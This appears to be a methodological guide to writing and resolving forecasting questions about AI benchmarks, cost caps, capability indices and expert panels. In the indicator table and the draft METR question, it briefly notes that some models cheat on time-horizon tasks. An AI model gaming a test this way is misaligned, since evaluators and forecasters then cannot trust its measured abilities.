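Independent testers usually run every model with the same setup, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does for its dashboard. However, that setup may suit some models better than others, and results can arrive after a question closes. Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.4 points lower with the standard scaffold than in Anthropic's normal result, but for Claude Fable 5 both kinds of test gave 95.0%.

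Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that scores for the same model and scaffold differed by up to 1.2%, depending on which company's servers ran the model. If a question's threshold is that close to the best score, the choice of provider could determine whether it is met.

Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* accepts official announcements from developers if they use the "standard" methodology and a single system, "not an ensemble of different approaches". It is unclear whether Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% counts under this rule, because the score came from one model but a second model chose the answer. The choice of source is narrower for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where Manifold uses the latest version that OpenAI officially reports and resolves the question as ambiguous if there are no results from 2026.

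### The task set and the version

A Manifold market with 16 traders, *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, shows how much the task set can matter. It concerned the best score in 2024. While it was running, its creator asked traders whether to switch to SWE-bench Verified and offered to keep the full set if most opposed the change. He added that it should be "a majority of people voting NO", which could mean votes against the proposal or traders who had bet NO.

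By the end of the year, the best score was about 62% on Verified and 29.38% on the full set. The market resolved NO, but switching to Verified would have made it resolve YES, so traders who voted on the rule had a stake in the result. A creator who finds a better benchmark after trading has begun should open a second market for it.

Two scores reported for the same benchmark may also cover different tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of Verified's 500 tasks because the other 23 did not run on its systems. Its 74.9% score would be 71.5% if GPT-5 had failed all 23 and 76.1% if it had solved them all. The omission probably changed the score by much less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but it expects a change of around 0.1 points.

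Changes to the test setup can matter more. Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade, version 2.0.0, raised scores significantly. If a model had scored 70% on the old version and 77% on the new one, a question with a 75% threshold would have resolved YES because of the upgrade alone. By 6 March, Epoch AI had made three smaller updates that it did not expect to affect existing scores. Each has a version number that a question could cite.

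A new version of a benchmark can raise some scores and lower others. When OSWorld-Verified replaced OSWorld, the benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% and that of OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. *Checking in on AI-2027* first compared a forecast for the old version with scores on the new one, and its author corrected the comparison after a reader noticed.

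### How AI Digest's rule works

AI Digest's surveys combine several of these choices in one rule. Any system counts if it works under realistic conditions and has no unfair advantage over the people it is compared with.

The resolver first looks for a systematic advantage, such as internet access that people did not have.

The rule excludes pass@k on SWE-bench Verified but not on every benchmark. On RE-Bench, Binksmith and colleagues accepted a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts per task and an automatic scorer chose the best. One of the human comparison scores also benefited from selection, since it was the best of eight runs.

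The last step is human cost parity, which caps spending at what a person would be paid for the same work. On RE-Bench, the Claude run cost about $1,300 and scored 0.61, while a typical human run cost $1,500 and scored 0.66.

For 2026 the survey added a procedure for calculating the allowance. It can be tried on five invented tasks:

| Task | Cost of human work |
|---|---|
| Correct an error message | $50 |
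| Repair a date field | $100 |
| Add a search filter | $150 |
| Find a memory leak | $400 |
| Rewrite a file importer | $1,000 |

The resolver first ranks the tasks by how much it costs to have people complete them, including failed attempts. Fixing the memory leak, for example, might cost $400 if one engineer charged $150 and failed before another fixed it for $250.

Suppose the AI solves three of the five tasks. The resolver adds up the costs of the three cheapest tasks, regardless of which three the AI solved, and gets $300. For each of the two unsolved tasks, the resolver adds $150, the highest cost among those three, which brings the total allowance to $600. This is what people would spend if they had a limit of $150 per task, finished the three cheapest, and spent the full $150 on each of the other two without finishing.

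| Tasks solved | Cheapest tasks | Added for unsolved tasks | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $150 | 3 × $100 | $450 |
| 3 | $300 | 2 × $150 | $600 |
| 4 | $700 | 1 × $400 | $1,100 |
| 5 | $1,700 | $0 | $1,700 |

An AI that spends $700 on the whole set and solves three tasks does not qualify, because the allowance for three tasks is $600. If it spends another $200 and solves a fourth, it qualifies, because its total of $900 is within the new allowance of $1,100. The procedure can also penalize a system that is good at expensive work. An AI that solves the error message, the memory leak and the file importer has done $1,450 worth of human work, but its allowance is still $600.

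### Judging unpublished costs

The procedure requires the cost of the AI's run, which developers seldom publish. In a comment on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a trader asked whether a $100,000 or $500,000 run would count as competitive with human wages. The organizers did not know what o3's run had cost. They started from a tweet suggesting that the cost was of the same order of magnitude as for o3's run on another benchmark, estimated what people would cost, and interpolated between o3's results. They gave a "low confidence" answer of 16% and later changed it to 24%. The trader's guess was 5–10%.

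The cost of human work also has to be estimated. For SWE-bench Verified, the screeners' time estimates allow a rough calculation. This calculation assumes that an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs 10 minutes for each of the 196 shortest tasks, 35 minutes for each of the 259 middle tasks and two hours for each of the 45 longest. A system that solves 400 of the 500 tasks would then have an allowance of about $21,000, or $42 per task.

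If one attempt costs $3, this is enough for 14 attempts at every task, so the cost rule doesn't necessarily exclude parallel attempts. But a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that Anthropic had used up to 256 attempts on a different benchmark. With that many, the rule would allow only 16 cents per attempt. AI Digest's 2025 question resolved at 80.9%, below Sonnet 4.5's 82.0%, so the resolver evidently left out the higher score, though the written rule would have allowed it if the run was cheap enough.

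Strict caps can also exclude systems that people choose to use. A company whose website is down might pay $500 for an AI to fix it in ten minutes, even if an engineer could fix it for $200 by the next day. Human cost parity is a reasonable rule for questions about replacing ordinary labour, but it fits less well for questions about speeding up urgent work or research. Writers of those questions should set a higher cap and specify the amount in advance.

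### A model clause

The following clause keeps most of AI Digest's principles but replaces the estimate of human cost with a fixed amount. The figures are for SWE-bench Verified:

1. "Use the task set and test version named when the question opens. A result must cover at least 95% of the tasks."
2. "Any scaffold is allowed. Nobody may help the system during a run or tell it which files to edit, and it may not look up the existing fix."
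3. "The system submits one answer per task. It may choose from several attempts without using the hidden tests if the tester publishes the cost and it is no more than $40 per task at the list prices on the test date."
4. "Outsiders must be able to use the system by the closing date."
5. "Developers' own results count if they describe the scaffold and the number of attempts. The highest qualifying score decides the question."
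6. "If the tester changes its setup, subtract the average change for models tested both ways from later scores. Annul the question if those changes differ by more than five points."
7. "Annul the question if there is no qualifying result."

This clause understates the best score when a developer keeps the cost of its parallel attempts private, but forecasters know this from the start. With the benchmark, dates and cap adjusted for each question, it gives these results:

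| Case | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Best "unassisted" SWE-bench score before 2025 | 29.38%, with no restriction on scaffolds |
| More than 50% on SWE-bench in 2024 | NO, because the full set has to stay |
| 85% on Verified by the end of August 2025 | Missed, with a best qualifying score of about 75% |
| AI Digest's 2025 question on Verified | 80.9%, because the 82.0% run has no published cost |
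| A question open during Epoch AI's 2026 upgrade | Later scores lose the average increase, or the question ends in annulment |
| Codeforces rating with an $80 cap | Annulled if no agent takes part, instead of 0% |

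## Choosing indicators and writing the question

Rules on attempts and budgets determine which result counts, but they don't help if the indicator is only weakly related to the outcome the forecaster wants to know about. A question writer should therefore name that outcome, list several candidate indicators and test each one before drafting any criteria.

### From an outcome to a list of candidates

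The claim "AI is good at programming" is too vague to rule out any measure. "AI does most software engineering" suggests using productivity trials, company records and repository benchmarks, while "AI speeds up AI research" requires different measures.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. One alternative it proposes is the capital share of AI research and development spending, the fraction spent on things like computing hardware rather than people. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. The share might rise if AI took over researchers' work, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

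METR's *Notes* include other candidate indicators. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records for an acceleration in discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains.

### Five tests for an indicator

**Link to the outcome.** A large change in the indicator should change a well-informed person's forecast of the outcome. The question writer can check this by asking a few people for the probability of the outcome, first with no assumptions and then assuming the indicator has reached a high value. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in their 2025 pilot survey for a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. Superforecasters' median probability rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended,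 month-long projects. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would give them little information, partly because many already expected it by 2027.

**Room to improve.** *A benchmark is a sensor* treats a benchmark as an instrument that measures ability only within a certain range. The best systems should be within that range both when the question opens and when it closes.

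**Resistance to contamination and optimization.** Developers should find it hard to raise the number without improving the skill.

**Regular publication by a stable source.** Someone must have both a reason and the money to produce the number until the deadline.

**Ease of resolution.** Two people who read the criteria and the source should reach the same answer.

The table applies these tests to the outcome "AI does most software engineering", for a question that opens in early 2027. The marks are judgements, and a different outcome would change the first column.

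| Family | Link to outcome | Room to improve | Resistance | Publication | Ease of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Poor: short puzzles with no existing code | Poor: AI already beats the best entrants | Good: every contest has new problems | Fair: regular contests, but few official AI entries | Fair: a named contest is clear, an estimated rating isn't |
| Repository benchmarks | Fair: real code, but mostly well-specified tasks | Fair: Verified is nearly full, newer sets aren't | Poor: public fixes and heavy tuning | Fair: frequent scores, but developers change benchmarks | Good: easy to look up if the writer names the setup |
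| Freelance payouts | Fair: clients paid for the work, but much of it isn't coding | Good: agents still fail most whole projects | Fair: people grade some of the work, but other tasks are public | Poor: few updates | Fair: a success rate is clear, a dollar total can change |
| Time horizon | Fair: long tasks, but tidier than real work | Good: no maximum if METR keeps adding longer tasks | Fair: varied tasks, but some models cheat | Fair: one known source with irregular dates | Fair: one number, but noisy and open to revision |
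| Productivity trials | Good: developers doing their own work | Good: no fixed ceiling | Fair: nothing to memorize, but developers can hold back tasks | Poor: few trials and no schedule | Poor: results differ between groups of developers |

One serious weakness can make a question useless, so the writer shouldn't simply add up the marks. For example, a trial that nobody runs can't settle a question, however close it would have been to real work. The writer should first drop any candidate with a poor link or no room to improve, then try to fix the remaining weaknesses.

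### Crisp benchmarks or outcomes

Forecasters disagree about how much relevance to give up for a clear answer. Metaculus lists careful specification as its first principle, so that everyone knows beforehand and afterwards which events count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* describes how IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran tournaments to measure how accurately crowds forecast geopolitics. IARPA needed many questions quickly and favoured ones that were easy to write and resolve, "at the expense of policy relevance". This was reasonable for measuring accuracy, which takes many resolved questions, but made the questions less useful to officials with a particular decision to make.

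Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still have very different AI timelines, because one thinks the scores mean less. It gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Even a perfectly written benchmark question couldn't show which of them is right.

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well may not forecast outcomes such as revenue well. In a Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra reports that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

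A benchmark alone is enough for tracking progress from one model release to the next. Someone deciding whether to train fewer engineers needs a question about engineers' work, even if that question takes longer to resolve.

### Private or regularly refreshed tasks

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private can make it last longer, but outsiders then can't check them. Regularly replacing the tasks lets people inspect the old ones, although the new ones may be easier or harder.

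The Forecasting Research Institute's question on LiveCodeBench Pro asks for the best score. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The institute says that scores on later sets may be lower, but the question will still resolve at 33% or higher. If one quarter's problems happen to be easy, the high score stands for the rest of the period.

The operator can reduce this problem by running an older model on each new set. If that model scored 40% on the last set and 50% on the new one, the new set is about ten points easier for a model of that ability. Running the older model adds to the cost of writing new tasks, and it becomes impossible if the developer withdraws that model.

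### Composite indices

An index that combines many benchmarks can continue after any one of them saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main example. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks, and its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with results for 264 models.

The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, then:

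Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. An 80% score therefore implies a capability of about 163 on WeirdML and 152 on ARC-AGI.

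Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models connect their benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. Epoch AI then rescales the capability estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

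The method can also adjust for faulty tasks if their share is known. For example, 43% of the tasks in the lower tiers of FrontierMath's first version had errors, so the highest fair score was 57%. Epoch AI would count a score of 40% as 40/57, or about 70%.

The slopes can also help in choosing a single benchmark. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would be useful for about 11 months, and one with WeirdML's slope for two and a half years.

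The general index has a drawback for coding questions because it also covers mathematics, chess puzzles, writing and much else. A model could score higher without programming any better, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

Epoch AI also publishes a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks. A model that scores 160 on this version and 155 on the general index is better at software engineering than its general score suggests. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the software engineering version can't show long-term progress in coding, because its scaling makes it rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A forecast that the software engineering ECI will reach 180 would therefore mostly be a forecast of general progress.

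No ECI value means that a model can do an engineer's job either. Epoch AI notes that the scale reflects task difficulty for AI models, not for people. Some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls a single scale for both "quite objectionable" and tries four separate skills instead. According to *General capability*, equal steps on the index represent equal differences in capability only under the statistical model's assumptions.

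A question on the index also needs rules for changes to past values. A model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds data about other models, and Epoch AI may eventually change the two fixed points. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves to *a* and GPT-5 to *b*, the resolver can convert a new value *x* back to the old scale:

Old-scale value = 130 + 20(*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

For example, if the new fixed points were 100 and 140, a model at 180 on the new scale would score 170 on the old one. The criteria should name the date on which the resolver reads the index, since later data could move a score across a threshold.

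### Panels that judge at resolution

A panel can judge outcomes that no benchmark captures, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the facts.

The METR pilot used this approach for its threefold acceleration. Its question was whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Growth in effective compute comes from bigger computing budgets and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computation, and its algorithms need half as much computation for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If effective compute had grown tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year for two years to match the total.

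This definition requires a way to decide when two models have the same performance, which is difficult if one is far more capable than the other. The pilot left the decision to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value. The survey didn't require anyone to appoint the panel, but a question resolved this way would need a real one.

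The definition left some ambiguity. METR found signs in the written answers that participants had understood the concepts differently. Experts generally thought the acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. If members of a real panel disagreed in the same way, the result could depend on who was on it.

A majority of the Forecasting Research Institute's existing panel decides how its question on artificial general intelligence resolves. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These thresholds leave less to the panelists' judgement, but no panelist could check every occupation.

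A question's wording can also leave unclear which number forecasters should give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects to a question about what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives one scenario a 51% chance and expects every panelist to choose whichever scenario happens. Their forecast of its vote share could be 100%, the most likely result, or 51%, the average. Asking for the probability that a majority will choose the scenario avoids the ambiguity.

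Another problem is how to score forecasters before the panel votes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on actual events, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The method can therefore keep people trying during a long wait, but it wouldn't expose an error that all the forecasters shared.

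Judges should also have to choose between clear answers. *Predictions* (2026) describes how the annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts. The report never edits a forecast's original wording and publishes a reason for each verdict, which are good rules for any panel. But of its ten forecasts for the past year, it counted two as hits, three as misses and five as "partials", and it would be hard to score a forecaster who had given one of those five a 70% chance.

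### Pairing a benchmark with real work

A writer can also ask about a benchmark and a real-world measure together. If the benchmark rises and the real-world measure doesn't, readers can see that the link between them has weakened. Epoch AI suggests collecting more real-world data, since respondents to AI Digest's survey may have done worse on real-world questions because they had less to extrapolate from.

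The pair is more informative if forecasters also give conditional probabilities. Suppose they give a 70% chance that a benchmark passes its threshold, and a 40% chance of the outcome if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of the outcome is:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

If the conditional probabilities were 32% and 30% instead, the benchmark would barely matter to the outcome, in these forecasters' view.

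Pairing takes more work, and one of the two conditional forecasts always goes unscored. The real-world measure may also be very uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of current coding uplift is 2, with a lower bound of around 1.04. The average in an internal Anthropic survey was 4. In the update's simple model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. That quantity is 1 at the median and 0.04 at the lower bound, so the lower starting point is 25 times smaller, or 4.6 doublings behind.

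Better measures may become available. In November 2026, METR described a pilot in which every participant had the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. Nobody had to give up AI, which avoids the main reason developers refused to join METR's earlier trial. However, this design measures the gain from a newer model rather than from AI as a whole, and one task can't represent a whole job.

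### Successor clauses

All four approaches can still fail if the source changes. A successor clause should name the person who decides, define a comparable replacement and state when to annul the question.

Manifold's copy of AI Digest's question on METR's doubling time switches to a new task suite if that suite is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length".

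Suppose METR replaces its suite during the year and gets these invented 50% horizons for the year's four record-setting models:

| Model | Release | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Month 0 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Q | Month 4 | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| R | Month 8 | 16 hours | 9 hours |
| S | Month 12 | Not tested | 18 hours |

The new suite is a clear successor because it comes from the same organization, measures the same thing and replaces the old one. But its tasks are harder at the same length, and the horizons of the first three models are 25%, 38% and 44% lower than on the old suite. The clause sets no limit on how much the suites can differ and still be comparable, and it has no rule for a successor that isn't comparable.

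A resolver could defend at least three answers. The doubling time is 4 months with only the old suite, 4.6 months with only the new one, and 5.3 months with the old values for the first three models and the new value for model S. Each answer falls in a different band of Manifold's market.

Mixing suites is sometimes harmless. When METR introduced its January 2026 suite, it had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. It got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. A modest change in difficulty has little effect on the slope over several years of very fast growth, but it can have a large effect over one year.

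A question about growth doesn't need the two suites to be equally difficult if one suite covers every model in the calculation. In the invented case, the new suite does, so the answer should be 4.6 months. A question about a fixed threshold does need comparable suites, because a 16-hour threshold is harder to reach on the new tasks. The following clause handles both cases:

1. "The named resolver decides within 30 days of the closing date and publishes the reasons. A named substitute takes over if the resolver is unavailable or has a stake in the answer."
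2. "For growth, use the newest version that covers every model in the calculation."
3. "For a threshold, use a new version if at least three models have results on both versions and none of those results differs by more than 20%. Otherwise use the last result on the old version."
4. "Annul the question if no version meets these rules and the source published nothing on the old version in the final 12 months."

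The 20% limit is arbitrary, but forecasters can take it into account from the start. The clause also has to cover a change in who takes part. The creator of the market on METR's second productivity trial added a rule for this in November 2025, while the trial was running. According to Manifold, the market would be judged on developers similar to the original group if METR was comfortable with that comparison. It would resolve N/A otherwise, or if no second study appeared before 1 August 2026.

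Annulling a question can bias its forecast if annulment is more likely when AI progresses quickly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that METR's tasks stay hard enough to measure the best models, and in that case a 20% chance that a model's time horizon passes the threshold. In the other 40% of cases, models become too capable for the tasks, and the chance of passing is 80%. The overall chance is 44%. If the question is annulled whenever the tasks are too easy, traders should price it at 20%. A separate question on the probability of annulment would warn readers of this bias.

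### A question for the end of 2028

Here is an invented draft with several common faults:

"Will AI do most software engineering by the end of 2028? The question resolves YES if a leading model scores at least 95% on SWE-bench or its successor, or if credible reports show that AI does most coding."

| Words in the draft | Fault |
|---|---|
| "most software engineering" | Could mean most hours, most code or most jobs |
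| "by the end of 2028" | Doesn't settle whether a result from January 2029 counts |
| "a leading model" | Could exclude a strong system from a small company |
| "at least 95%" | Claude Mythos 5 has already passed this on Verified |
| "SWE-bench" | Doesn't name a task set |
| "or its successor" | Several benchmarks could qualify, and nobody is named to choose |
| "or if credible reports" | Lets a company's count of AI-written code decide the answer |

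It also has no rule for annulment. A better version separates what models can do, how much they help developers, and whether they do most of the work.

**Question 1: Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least 32, 128 or 512 hours?** Each threshold has its own yes-or-no answer.

- "Use the highest central estimate on METR's time horizon page on 30 June 2029 for any system released by 31 December 2028."
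- "Task length means the working time of one skilled person. Count detected cheating as failure. The successor clause above applies, with Question 1's resolver as the judge."
- "A lower bound resolves every threshold at or below it as YES. Annul any higher threshold if METR has no central estimate for that system."
- "Annul all thresholds that remain open if METR publishes no new estimate after 1 January 2028."

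The thresholds are far apart because the forecast is very uncertain. METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. By the end of 2028, it would reach about 70 hours if it doubled every seven months, and about 770 hours if it doubled every four.

**Question 2: Will a randomized trial find that AI at least doubles developers' speed?**

- "The trial must take place in 2028, and its results must be public by 30 June 2029."
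- "At least 50 professional developers must work on tasks from their own projects. The researchers must decide at random when each developer may use AI."
- "Resolves YES if the central estimate of uplift is 2 or more, and NO if it is lower. If several trials qualify, use the one with the most developers."
- "Exclude any estimate that its authors call unreliable. Annul the question if no trial qualifies."

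This question has a high risk of annulment, so the writer should ask research groups about their plans before opening it, or help pay for a trial.

**Question 3: Will a panel judge that AI did most software engineering in the United States in the last quarter of 2028?**

- "Software engineering means designing, writing, testing, reviewing and maintaining software for pay. Weight each task by the hours a skilled engineer would need without AI."
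- "AI did a task if people spent less than a tenth of those hours on it, including the time they spent giving instructions and checking the result."
- "The writer names 15 panelists when the question opens, including at least five engineering managers. Nobody on the panel may work for an AI developer or forecast the question."
- "Panelists receive the results of Questions 1 and 2 and any company records that the writer can obtain. They vote privately by 30 September 2029 and publish their reasons."
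- "Resolves YES if more than half of the votes are that AI did over half of the weighted work. Otherwise it resolves NO. Annul the question if fewer than 11 panelists vote."

Forecasters should answer Question 3 twice, once assuming Question 1's 128-hour threshold resolves YES and once assuming it resolves NO. If they give 35% and 5%, they consider the time horizon a useful guide to who will do the work. If the threshold resolves YES and the panel votes NO, Question 2 can help explain why. A high uplift would suggest that AI makes engineers much faster but still needs a lot of their time.

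Question 3 would take Metaculus' administrators too long to resolve themselves. The writer would need another organization to run the panel, so that the administrators only have to look up the published vote.
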